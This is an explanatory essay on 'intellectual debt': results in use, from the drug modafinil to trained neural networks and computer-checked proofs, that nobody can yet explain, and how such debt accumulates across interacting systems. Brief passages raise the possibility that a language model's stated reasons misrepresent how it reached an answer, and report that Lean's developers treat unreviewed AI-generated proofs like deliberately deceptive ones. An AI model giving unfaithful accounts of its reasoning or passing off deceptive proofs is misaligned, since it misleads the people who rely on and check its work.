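# Intellectual debt: what happens when machine results that work pile up unexplained

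## Using answers before anyone can explain them

Intellectual debt is a name for results that people use because they work, although nobody can yet explain why. Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, introduced the term in 2019. His first example was modafinil, a drug that doctors prescribe for the excessive sleepiness that comes with narcolepsy, sleep apnoea and shift work disorder. The United States approved it in 1998 under the brand name Provigil. In the drug's official label, Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), the section on mechanism of action begins: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." The 1998 label, *Provigil (modafinil)*, has nearly the same sentence.

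Two nine-week placebo-controlled trials with 558 patients established that modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy more awake, and laboratory work has given some clues about how. Modafinil binds to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and it has no waking effect in mice that lack this protein. These findings suggest a mechanism like amphetamine's, except that haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, counteracts amphetamine's waking effect in rats but not modafinil's. Cephalon lists these findings directly after saying that the mechanism is unknown, and together they do not explain it.

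The trials are an example of verification, which means establishing that a result is correct or performs as claimed, whether or not anyone knows why. An explanation is an account of why a result holds or works that lets people predict when the result will fail or see how to change it. Understanding is the ability to use an explanation, which includes restating it, applying it to a new case and telling where it stops applying. Pharmacologists have good verification for modafinil but only part of an explanation.

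Zittrain set out the idea in *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, a July 2019 essay in The New Yorker, and called the pattern "answers first, explanations later". He published a second version, *Intellectual Debt* (2019), on Medium the same month, and a chapter with the same title followed in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The pattern comes from the way companies look for drugs. Researchers test many substances on cultured cells or animals, then take the best and safest to trials in people. A success may prompt research that soon explains it, or the explanation may take most of a century, as it did for aspirin.

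Zittrain says intellectual debt accrues when people accept answers "without independently trying to ascertain the theories that might animate them". His research centre at Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center, quotes this in *Intellectual Debt*, its notice of his Medium essay. By this account, a machine's unexplained prediction creates debt once a hospital acts on it, but not while it sits unused in a file.

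### Why machine learning spreads the pattern

According to Zittrain, intellectual debt before machine learning was confined to a few fields suited to trial and error, especially medicine. Machine learning is also trial and error, done by computer, and it can work on almost any question for which someone has collected enough examples. His cases range from recognising cats in photographs to predicting which hospital patients are likely to die. The tools are also cheap to adopt. A particle accelerator requires a consortium of wealthy governments, while a company can train a model on data that no university department has. Unexplained answers can therefore come into use in many fields at once, often through businesses that don't particularly need a theory.

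A trained model is a long list of numbers together with a fixed recipe of arithmetic. The recipe takes an input in numerical form, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and combines it with the numbers in the list, mostly by multiplying and adding, through many layers. At the end comes an output, for instance a 97 per cent score for "cat". Engineers call the numbers in the list weights, and nobody chooses them one by one. They usually start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. Training then runs through a large collection of examples, in the simplest case ones that people have already labelled with the right answer. After each batch a program measures the error and works out, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It then moves each weight a little in that direction:

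new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

After enough rounds, errors become rare, and the engineers test the model on examples they kept out of training. If it does well on those, they have verified it, at least for inputs of that kind.

In a very small model, the weights can amount to an explanation. A model might predict a patient's risk from age, blood pressure and cholesterol, all put on the same scale, with one weight for each. Anyone could then see from the weights that age counts, say, twice as much as blood pressure, and could guess for which patients that will mislead. A large neural network has millions or billions of weights, and a value of 0.0137 in its fortieth layer means nothing on its own, because its effect depends on what thousands of other weights do with the same input. The builders can print every weight and repeat the calculation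 that led to an answer, but they may still not know what in a photograph led to the answer "cat", or which photograph would produce a wrong one. The training program kept each value because it lowered the error, and no engineer had a further reason that could have been documented. A system is called opaque when its users cannot follow its workings, even if they can inspect every part.

Zittrain described the classifiers and predictors of 2019 as systems that only answer and cannot give reasons. That description is now out of date, because language models produce a paragraph of reasons whenever a user asks for one. But the same opaque arithmetic produces that paragraph, so somebody still has to find out whether it is a true account of how the model reached its answer.

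### What worries Zittrain, and what does not

Zittrain gives three reasons for concern. First, people who do not know why a system works cannot easily foresee how it will fail, and someone who wants it to fail can exploit that. Students at MIT, for example, altered a photograph of a cat so that Google's classifier identified it as guacamole. Second, unexplained systems will interact, since some will take in data that others produce, and problems can build up between systems that nobody meant to connect. Third, research may shift from developing theories to finding answers, because companies are often satisfied with predictions that work and funding may go to that kind of research.

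He begins his argument about interaction with drugs whose mechanisms are unknown. As these drugs multiply, he writes in The New Yorker, the number of tests needed to find the harmful combinations must grow exponentially, whereas people who understood the mechanisms could predict those combinations in advance. The growth is exponential if testers must check combinations of every size. Ten drugs make 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty make over a million. If only pairs matter, the number grows much more slowly, from 45 to 190.

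The Provigil label supports his claim about prediction but also narrows it. Pharmacologists know in some detail how the liver breaks modafinil down, so Cephalon can warn that carbamazepine or rifampin may alter the level of modafinil in the blood, and that modafinil may make hormonal contraceptives less effective. These warnings don't depend on knowing how the drug keeps people awake. Even when part of a result is unexplained, the part that is understood may be enough to predict a given risk.

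Zittrain also recounts how the biologist Michael Eisen learned from a student in 2011 that the cheapest copy of a used book, *The Making of a Fly*, cost $1.7 million on Amazon. After watching the listing for several days, Eisen inferred that one seller kept its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other reset its price every day to 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, but together they raised both prices by roughly 27 per cent a day (0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a copy that began at $100 would have reached $1.7 million in about six weeks.

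The episode is good evidence that parts that are sensible on their own can produce absurd results together. It is weaker evidence about unexplained parts, because each rule was a single multiplication that an outsider could work out from the prices alone. Zittrain expects that thousands of interacting machine-learning systems will be much harder to predict. He may well be right, but his closest real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which he does not attribute to machine learning. In that crash, automated trading took more than a trillion dollars off the main US share indices for 36 minutes.

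He cites Mohammed AlQuraishi on the shift in research. AlQuraishi studies protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids takes its three-dimensional shape. In December 2018, after a machine-learning model had predicted protein shapes far more accurately than human researchers could, AlQuraishi wrote an essay in which he tried to reconcile himself to the loss of theory in his field. He also told an interviewer that conceptual papers carried far less prestige. This is one scientist's account of one field, though he was well placed to give it.

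Zittrain accepts some intellectual debt and calls it "indispensable" in some cases. Treatments that nobody fundamentally understands have saved millions of lives, and few patients would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. He is content to eat the pizza if a model invents a good recipe, but he wants to know more when a model makes predictions about health. He worries about the accumulated debt, because each use of an unexplained answer may be reasonable on its own while nobody keeps track of the total. He therefore proposes a public balance sheet of where such answers are in use.

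### Technical debt and machine-checked proof

The phrase "intellectual debt" follows an older one from software engineering, "technical debt". Cunningham (1992) wrote in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* that "shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up development, as long as the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, every minute programmers spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest. Fowler gives an example in *Technical Debt*. If a new feature takes six days to add to a messy program but would have taken four in a tidy one, the two extra days are the interest.

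*Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, credits Cunningham with the concept of technical debt, although his report does not use the term. The article extends the concept beyond first-time code, and the term now covers any future work that a team creates by building a system quickly in a way that makes later changes harder. Cunningham already saw that immature code may run well and please the customer, but that too much of it makes a program "unmasterable", so that each programmer knows only part of it.

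Technical debt and intellectual debt can occur separately. A bank with tangled old code has technical debt, even if a patient reader could still trace the reason for every line. Engineers may also write a tidy, well-documented training program that produces a model whose answers none of them can explain. This is intellectual debt, and rewriting the program would not reduce it.

In mathematics, too, a result can be verified without being explained, and software can do much of the verifying. A proof assistant, such as the widely used Lean, checks each logical step of a proof written in a formal language. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects the result. *What is the kernel?* explains that the Lean kernel is small so that users need not trust the rest of the software that helped produce the proof.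 Acceptance means that the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the files. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what can still go wrong. The formal statement may not mean what its author intended, which a human reader has to judge: if someone mistypes a condition so that no number can meet it, the theorem becomes trivially true and the kernel will accept it. An earlier result on which the proof depends may contain a gap, which Lean's users mark with the word "sorry". A tick still appears beside the theorem, and the reader has to request a list of the axioms to detect the gap. The checker itself may also have a bug. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones, and for high-risk cases they recommend a sealed-off environment and a second, independently written checker. A proof that passes all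 these checks is about as well verified as anything people produce, but its readers may still not know why the theorem is true or where else the method would work.

### Growth, compounding and limits

Zittrain says the debt compounds, but he uses the word loosely. In The New Yorker, he applies it to cases in which people rely for decades on something they do not fully understand. Those cases show that the debt can last, but not that it grows. In the abstract of his 2022 chapter, he describes the debt as "compounding quickly" in AI but gives no mechanism or measurement.

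The explanation backlog is the number of results in use that have not been explained. If fifty unexplained results enter use every year, researchers explain thirty, and none drops out of use, the backlog grows by twenty a year for as long as those rates hold. It compounds only if the existing backlog causes part of the growth, for instance because each unexplained component makes the next one harder to explain. Either kind of growth could be limited, because old results go out of use, sometimes before anyone has explained them, and machines might come to do some of the explaining.

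## What is owed, by whom, and how far the comparison with a loan holds

Counting a backlog of unexplained results requires deciding when a result counts as explained, and to whom. A result can be reliable in tests, verified, explained, or understood by particular people, and these are easy to confuse. It is reliable in tests if it gave right answers in the cases tried. Verifying it means establishing a claim that covers more than those cases, such as "this drug keeps people with narcolepsy more awake" or "this holds for every whole number". An explanation can be published for everyone, but only people who can use it understand the result.

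A claim can be reliable across a very large number of cases without having been verified. The mathematician George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for any whole number from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers up to it have an odd number of prime factors (8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, has three). The conjecture holds for every number up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one. Mathematicians can rule out such exceptions with a proof, but people who test drugs or trained models cannot, so they instead verify a statistical claim about patients or inputs like the ones in the test.

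### A drug, a network and a theorem

Trials verified that modafinil helps patients stay awake, but they lasted only nine weeks, so they establish less about a patient's fifth year on the drug. Pharmacologists can explain how the liver breaks modafinil down, but not how the drug helps patients stay awake. It is therefore more exact to apply "verified" and "explained" to individual claims about a result than to the result as a whole.

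If a company publishes every weight of a large neural network, the network is no longer secret, but it is still opaque. Outsiders can verify the company's claims about its performance, yet they are no closer to explaining its results than its builders were. At one weight per second, a person would need about 220 years to read seven billion weights, and would end up with a list of numbers.

The four-colour theorem is a harder case. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need a fifth colour and considering the smallest of them. They listed small clusters of regions, called configurations, and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that each configuration is "reducible", meaning that if a map that needs a fifth colour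 contains it, some smaller map needs a fifth colour too. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour. The list had more than 1,000 entries, and Appel and Haken needed a computer to show that each was reducible (Beisbart 2021, *Opacity thought through*).

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can check it definitively by hand, and he concluded that Appel and Haken's proof is not. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations with a computer's help. Their dispute is about verification rather than explanation. A reader can follow the proof's strategy in the few sentences above, but for any single configuration the main reason available is that the calculation came out right.

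In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston, a leading geometer, argued that mathematicians' work is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one part of it. He took the controversy over Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem as a sign that mathematicians wanted to understand, not that they doubted the theorem. By his standard, a proof that only a computer has gone through can settle a question and still leave mathematicians with much of their work to do.

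### Opaque to whom, and when

Later writers on opacity usually start from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for trusting its output. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. A claim that something is opaque is therefore incomplete unless it names a person and a time. For example, how aspirin works was opaque to everyone for most of a century, and it is still opaque to most people who take it.

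Humphreys holds that the computations in most simulations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow in practice. He separates this from the division of labour in science, where no one person understands a whole project. *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* describes such a division in the processing of space-telescope data. The raw measurements go through a sequence of steps, and the person or group carrying out each step relies on the soundness of the one before. An astronomer who studies the final image may be unable to account for all of it but can ask somebody about each step, whereas there may be nobody to ask about the fortieth layer of a neural network.

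Beisbart objects that Humphreys never makes clear what the relevant elements are. If they are a few large stages of a computation, a scientist can know them, and the computation is not opaque. If they are single additions and multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. The published network presents the same difficulty, because one can divide it into a few dozen layers or into billions of multiplications. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He wrote this about simulations, but the definition suits neural networks well because it does not depend on how one divides the arithmetic. It also allows for partial explanations, such as the one pharmacologists have for modafinil.

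Both accounts measure opacity against human abilities. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity does not come from any observer's limits. If he is right, better-trained experts would not remove all of it.

### Whose understanding counts

If intellectual debt covers only what nobody can explain, one expert anywhere who can explain a result clears the debt. This rule makes sense for a drug or a theorem, because the expert can publish the explanation and others can learn to use it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave reasons to doubt that the rule works for software.

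Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is a theory that the programmers hold, and that the program text is secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which a person who has a theory can do something and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can tell which part of the world each piece of it deals with, why the piece is as it is, and how best to change the program when demands change. Naur thought that no document could contain all this. To change a program well, someone has to see that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He compared this to recognising a face or a tune, for which nobody can write down the criteria.

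His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group had the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity, even though the compiler already had facilities for the purpose, which the documents discussed at length. Members of the first group saw this instantly and offered simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

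Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up. A dead program may still run and give useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone and advised new teams to rewrite the program from scratch. His evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. It comes from the compiler and one large industrial monitoring system, and it shows only that documents were not enough for those teams.

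A programmer's theory of a program can also go out of date as the program changes. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, describes an imaginary engineer who wrote the code that retries failed payments in a payment service. Each payment carries a unique key so that the service can recognise a repeated request and avoid charging the customer twice. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework this code. She reviews and approves every change, and all the tests pass. Then customers report duplicate charges. She goes straight to the check that compares keys and finds it working as she designed it. But one of the changes had moved where the service creates the key, so each retry now gets a new key and looks like a new payment. In Humphreys's terms, the process was transparent to her three years ago and is opaque to her now.

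Whose understanding matters depends on what people may need to do next. Mathematicians who want to build on a theorem need the community working in the field to understand it. When a payment service starts charging people twice, whoever has to repair it needs to understand it, and an expert who left for another company two years ago is little help. A count of results that nobody in the world can explain will understate this problem, because it leaves out systems that someone understands but the people repairing them do not.

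### Five kinds of debt

As AI systems began to write more code, people in software began using several terms close to Zittrain's. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, wrote in early 2026 about "cognitive debt", the gap between a system's evolving structure and a team's shared understanding of how and why it works and how to change it. She locates this debt in people, whereas technical debt is in the code. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes her story of a student team that, seven or eight weeks into a project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The story illustrates the idea, though it is one teacher's report of one team. She adds that rewriting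 code would not be enough to repay such a debt, because the lost knowledge was spread across people, documents, tests and conversations.

In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) defines "comprehension debt" as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. He treats it as another name for cognitive debt. He thinks it is harder to notice than technical debt, because technical debt slows people down as it builds up, while code that nobody understands can look clean and pass its tests.

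Ginac's "epistemological debt" is the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer can currently explain. He argues that programmers cannot remove it by changing the code, as they can with technical debt. Generating the code again makes it worse, because nobody understands the new version either. His paper is a conceptual proposal, and he has not yet run the study he designed to test it.

Most software projects in trouble probably have several of these debts at once. If one takes the definitions literally, each can still occur alone.

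| Debt | What is missing | A case with this debt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code that is easy to change | Two programmers typed a tax rate into forty places in a payroll program. Both know all forty, and each new rate costs them an afternoon. |
| Intellectual | An explanation that anyone has | Doctors prescribe modafinil, and nobody knows how it keeps people awake. No code or software team comes into it. |
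| Cognitive | A team's shared understanding | One of five developers designed a tidy program and can explain all of it. The other four cannot. |
| Comprehension | Human knowledge of the code itself | An AI system wrote a simple routine that fetches records from a database. The team knows what it does and can guess how, but nobody has read it. |
| Epistemological | A maintainer who can explain the behaviour | A firm uses a well-written compression library. Its authors, who work elsewhere, can explain its behaviour, but nobody at the firm can. |

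The database routine is adapted from Willison, who calls such code cognitive debt that doesn't matter, since anyone can test it and then skim the code to be sure. By Storey's definition there is hardly any debt, because the team still knows how its system works. The compression library is the weakest of the five cases, because a team that cannot explain part of its program's behaviour has usually lost some of its shared understanding too. The example works only if the firm's developers still agree on what the library is for and how they would replace it. For a trained model that nobody can explain, Ginac's term and Zittrain's refer to the same thing.

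### When each part has someone who understands it

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge who previously led a team at Amazon, uses Zittrain's term for a different situation. In *Intellectual Debt and the Death of the Programmer*, Lawrence (2020) explains that engineers build large systems by "separation of concerns". They split a complex task into simpler ones and give each to a small team, typically of four to ten people, that builds and maintains one component. Each team can explain its own component, but nobody is responsible for explaining the whole. Managers can't check the state of software by looking at it, as they could with a half-built bridge. Companies come to depend on the veteran engineer who is closest to understanding the whole system, whom Lawrence calls Lancelot. Lancelot has to review every change, becomes overloaded and eventually loses track too.

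Once a service is running, other teams can also use it for purposes its builders never considered. The builders may have carefully tested a model for fairness in one kind of decision, but those tests provide little evidence about its fairness in another.

Lawrence partly disagrees with Zittrain about individual models. He thinks that engineers who know what decision a model serves can maintain it by monitoring and retraining it. They can see how its answer changes when they change the input, approximate it near one case with a simple formula, or collect test cases that probe its accuracy and fairness. He regards neglecting this work as poor maintenance, and so as technical debt. He may have been too optimistic, even when he gave the talk in February 2020. These methods describe a model's behaviour around the cases that someone thought to examine, but they don't explain its behaviour elsewhere.

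Lawrence's point about whole systems does not depend on that judgement. Even if engineers could explain every model perfectly, they might not be able to explain what happens when thirty components feed data to one another. He proposed that engineers declare every flow of data between components in a common language, so that a program can trace which inputs affect a given decision and engineers can run new tests on a component when it is put to new uses. His team at Amazon had built such a language, called Milan, but he presented the larger scheme as research that still needed testing on real problems.

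### Principal, interest, lender, due date and default

A borrower knows the principal when signing for a loan. The nearest equivalent for intellectual debt is the stock of unexplained results, or for Ginac the unexplained share of a system's behaviour, and neither has a price. O'Reilly's *On Exactitude in Technical Debt* calls it a category error to equate even technical debt with a sum of money. A software team can at least estimate how many days it would need to tidy its code, but nobody can estimate in advance whether finding a drug's mechanism will take one laboratory a year or the whole field most of a century. If a process is essentially opaque to human beings, people can never repay the debt in full.

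The rough counterpart of interest is the extra work people do because they lack an explanation, such as testing a drug again in each new group of patients because nobody can predict how they will respond. Osmani writes that comprehension debt "accrues interest rapidly", but he gives no rate. Whether the interest compounds, growing with the debt already there, is a separate question.

Unlike a loan, intellectual debt has no lender to assess whether a hospital or a software company can handle another unexplained result, or to refuse it further credit. Banks limit borrowing partly out of self-interest, and intellectual debt has no similar limit. The people who will face the consequences, such as future maintainers or patients, may never have agreed to the debt. Lawrence's small teams are a partial exception, since a team that has to keep its own component running must deal with the problems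 its shortcuts cause.

Intellectual debt also has no due date. Ginac's debt falls due when a system fails and nobody on hand can work out why, and a dead program's falls due when somebody wants it changed. Either could happen tomorrow or never. If nobody can then make the repair, that might be called a default, but the loss falls on the users, whereas in a loan default it falls on the bank. Users can also end the debt by giving up the system. A hospital that stops using a model no longer needs to know how it works, but someone who scraps a car bought with a loan still owes the bank for it.

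### A debt that never reaches zero, or an option

Another objection to the word "debt" is that it implies a debt-free state is achievable. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) make this argument in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* about technical debt in machine-learning systems, focusing on feedback. If a prosecutor's office uses a model to decide which cases deserve attention, that attention changes which cases succeed, and the outcomes become data for the next model. Cleaning up the system does not remove this loop. The argument also applies to explanations, because an account of why the model's predictions were right last year may no longer hold once the office has acted on them.

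The objection that people are unlikely ever to explain everything in use is right. But calling unexplained results a debt doesn't imply that all of them must be explained, since companies and governments carry debts for as long as they exist. People can also explain individual results later, as they did with aspirin. The objection is a good reason not to aim for a total of zero, but it has no bearing on whether the total is rising.

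Freeman (2010), in *Bad code isn’t Technical Debt, it’s an unhedged Call Option*, argues that a loan is too predictable to compare with messy code, and instead uses a call option, an idea he credits to Chris Matts. The seller of a call option takes a payment now, called the premium, and must sell something later at a fixed price if the buyer asks. Freeman imagines selling the right to buy 10,000 chocolate Santas at 56 pence each until 10 December. If the market price stays low, he keeps the premium and owes nothing more. If it rises to 72 pence and he has no stock, he must buy at 72 and sell at 56, losing £1,600 minus the premium. He is "unhedged" because he has arranged no protection, and his loss has no upper limit because the price could keep rising.

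A programmer who adds a feature without tidying up the code likewise gets the benefit at once. If nobody touches that code again, tidying it would have been a waste. The untidy code becomes a problem, perhaps suddenly, when a large client needs the program on a different platform, when a regulator demands a new report, or when everyone who remembered how the code worked has left.

When people who remember leave, understanding is lost, so Freeman's model suits unexplained results at least as well as untidy ones. In an invented example, one organisation pays £5 in interest every year, while another has a one in fifty chance each year of a £250 bill and otherwise pays nothing. Both pay £5 a year on average, but the second has an 82 per cent chance of paying nothing for ten years (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Its managers could easily conclude from their own records that unexplained results are free.

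One reader of Freeman's post objected that options expire while unpaid debts don't. For intellectual debt, this makes the option a better comparison, because the need for an explanation ends when people stop using the result, though no contract sets the date. Another reader thought the option was a better model but a worse metaphor, since few people know how options work and few programmers write bad code as deliberately as someone sells an option. Freeman replied that he was partly trying to alarm finance people, who are used to debt and not much troubled by it.

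The option is a poor model for one common problem, however. Willison had AI systems add whole features to some of his projects without reviewing the code, and each one made the project harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide with confidence what to do next. The difficulty built up gradually, as interest does. An unexplained result that people leave alone is more like an option, and one that they keep changing or building on is more like a loan. Both still resemble debt in that the benefit comes first and the problems come later, often for somebody else, and people can reduce the problems by finding an explanation in the meantime. Zittrain's public balance sheet could list unexplained results and who depends on them, but it could not add them up to a sum of money, because the items have no price or due date.

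## How unexplained components make one another harder to explain

Suppose a hospital uses twenty prediction models that nobody can explain, each in a different department and none connected to another. If the hospital buys a twenty-first, researchers have one more model to explain, but the other twenty are no harder to explain than before. The intellectual debt grows by addition. It would compound if the new model made the others harder to explain, or vice versa.

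Unexplained components could make one another harder to explain because one may depend on another, they may interact, people may connect them without recording the connection, or the people who could explain them may leave.

### Dependence

In a chain of five models where each takes the output of the one below as an input, an analyst who wants to explain why the top model rated a patient as high-risk also has to explain the outputs of the other four. If each model takes a year to explain and the analyst has to work upwards, the top model won't be explained for five years, even if it is no more complicated than the others. In this simple form, dependence delays explanations without adding to the total work, which is still one year per model. Explaining the bottom model also helps explain all those above it.

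Engineers create more work when they build one model around another's faults. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 Google paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes a pattern called a correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs answers to a slightly different one. The quick solution is to train a small second model that corrects the first model's output. Another team may then train a third model to correct the second.

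For example, a delivery firm's model might predict journey times that are four minutes too short whenever it rains. Engineers in another city build on that model and train a correction that adds four minutes in the rain. If the original model's owners later repair it, every rainy-day prediction in the second city becomes four minutes too long. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", because making any one part more accurate can make the whole system worse. The correction is also hard to explain by examining the correction model alone, because the reason for the extra four minutes is a fault in the original model, which its owners may have since repaired.

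Engineers can avoid the cascade by giving the original model enough information to tell the two cities apart, or by building a separate model. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) extends the idea to chains of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. Both an error in one agent and a later correction of it can spread to the agents downstream.

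### Interaction

Components that work well separately may behave badly together, so people who cannot predict the combined behaviour have to test it. The number of tests depends on which combinations matter. If only pairs matter, there are n(n − 1)/2 combinations of n components, because each component can pair with n − 1 others and halving the product avoids counting each pair twice. If groups of any size matter, each component is either in or out, which gives 2ⁿ selections. Subtracting the empty selection and the n selections with a single member leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more.

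| Components | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Pairs if each component connects to only three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 15 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 30 |
| 40 | 780 | about 1.1 trillion | 60 |

Zittrain's word "exponentially" therefore describes growth in the number of groups of every size, but not in the number of pairs, which grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A twenty-first component adds 20 pairs to the existing 190, but 1,048,575 groups to the existing 1,048,555. The number of pairs also compounds, but far more slowly, because each new component adds one more pair than the last one did. Which count applies depends on whether some harmful effects appear only when three or more components interact.

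The last column shows why engineers split large systems into parts with few connections. If each part exchanges data with only three others, the number of pairs that need testing grows in proportion to the number of parts, so interaction alone causes no compounding.

Explaining only some components helps less than one might expect. Suppose people can predict how two components will behave together only if they can explain both. If they can explain ten of twenty components, they can predict 45 of the 190 pairs, which is less than a quarter. Explaining the other ten would let them predict the remaining 145.

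The smallest possible case has two components, like the two Amazon sellers whose rules drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*. The first seller slightly undercut the second, who added about 27 per cent to the first's price, so each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a book that began at $50 would have passed $1.7 million after 44 rounds. The real price reached $23,698,655.93, about eleven rounds beyond $1.7 million, on 18 April, when one of the sellers noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). These listings were for new copies. A used copy was priced at $35, according to Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*.

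If the second seller had added 0.1 per cent instead of 27, each round would have multiplied the price by about 0.9993, and both prices would have drifted slowly down. Whether the prices keep rising depends on the product of the two sellers' multipliers, so someone who fully understood one seller's rule could not have predicted the outcome without knowing the other's. Predicting a system like this requires explaining every component, but those explanations are not enough on their own.

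Machine learning makes it harder to limit the connections between components. In ordinary software, a programmer can often change one part without affecting the rest, as long as the part still accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. A trained model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter how the model uses the others. If a hospital starts to record patients' ages more accurately and then retrains a model that uses age and postcode, the new model may rely more on age and less on postcode, even though nobody changed the postcode data. An analyst's account from last year of what postcode contributes may then be wrong for the new model. Sculley and colleagues call this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs.

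They also observe that improving one model can make a group of models worse. Suppose three models decide each case by majority vote. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. If the first model is then replaced with one that is wrong 8 per cent of the time, but only in cases where the second is also wrong, those two outvote the third in all of those cases. The majority is now wrong in 8.2 per cent of cases, even though tests of the new model on its own would show an improvement.

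Old code can interact with new code in the same way. Teams often try out a new method by adding it to a working program behind an on-off switch. Ten such switches allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

### Connections that nobody recorded

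Counting pairs is useful only if someone has a list of the components and their connections, and for machine learning systems that list is often incomplete. A team may write its model's predictions to a log or a shared file, and other engineers in the company may feed them into their own system. Sculley and colleagues call such a system an undeclared consumer. The first team does not know whom to warn before changing the model, and when the second system starts to malfunction, its engineers may not think to check whether another team changed a model. Sculley and colleagues warn that engineers short of time will use whatever signal is most convenient unless something prevents them.

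Fixing an error in one team's component can cause errors in another's, even when the second team knows it depends on the first. Suppose a signal has always been 10 per cent too high, and a model trained on it has adjusted for this. If the signal's owners correct it without telling anyone, the model's predictions will be wrong. The model's owners can use a frozen copy of the old signal until they have tested the new one, but the copy goes out of date and both versions have to be maintained.

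Some connections run through the outside world and don't appear in any program. One system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. A change to either alters what visitors click, and those clicks become training data for both. Trading models at two investment companies can affect each other through market prices, even if the companies share no code or data. The Amazon sellers' rules were also linked this way, through public listings. A single system can also alter its own future data, like the model in the prosecutor's office that De Unánue and Sobrino describe.

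Unrecorded connections make the other mechanisms worse, since nobody can test an interaction or follow a dependence without knowing it exists. They are partly avoidable. Compilers already trace which piece of code uses which, and the Google engineers argued that companies need similar tools for data, along with limits on who can read a model's output. AI agents have given the problem a new form. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* gives examples such as agents that share intermediate results without an agreed interface and agents that depend on one another through a shared memory.

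### Losing the people who can explain

Knowledge of a connected system disappears faster than knowledge of its parts. Suppose each of ten components has one engineer who can explain it, and each engineer has a 90 per cent chance of staying another year. Explaining the whole system may require all ten engineers, and if they decide independently, the chance that they all stay is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). With two engineers for each component, the chance that every component still has someone who can explain it rises to about 90 per cent.

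The losses can compound because a replacement learns partly from colleagues. A new engineer who takes over one component can ask the people responsible for neighbouring components what they send it and what they expect back. If those people have also left, the newcomer has to reconstruct several components at once. Naur's compiler fits this pattern. Its design survived while its original authors could still advise, and deteriorated under later programmers who had no help from them. This is a single old case, but the same program went through both situations.

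### Whether debt spreads in practice

Nearly all the research on whether debt spreads concerns technical debt. It is relevant to intellectual debt because both involve many of the same connections between components, but the evidence is indirect, since code that is hard to change may still be easy to explain.

In *The Danger of Architectural Technical Debt*, Martini and Bosch (2015) studied seven sites at five large international software companies. They found that some shortcuts in a system's overall design are contagious, meaning that other parts of the system develop the same problem. The extra work that the debt causes, known as interest, may then grow faster than linearly. They also describe vicious circles, in which developers who are under time pressure and only weakly aware of the debt create more of it. In a follow-up, *On the interest of architectural technical debt*, they say that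 the interest is potentially compound and its growth "possibly exponential". This caution is appropriate because their qualitative account of how debt spreads inside companies is better evidence that contagion exists than of any particular rate of growth.

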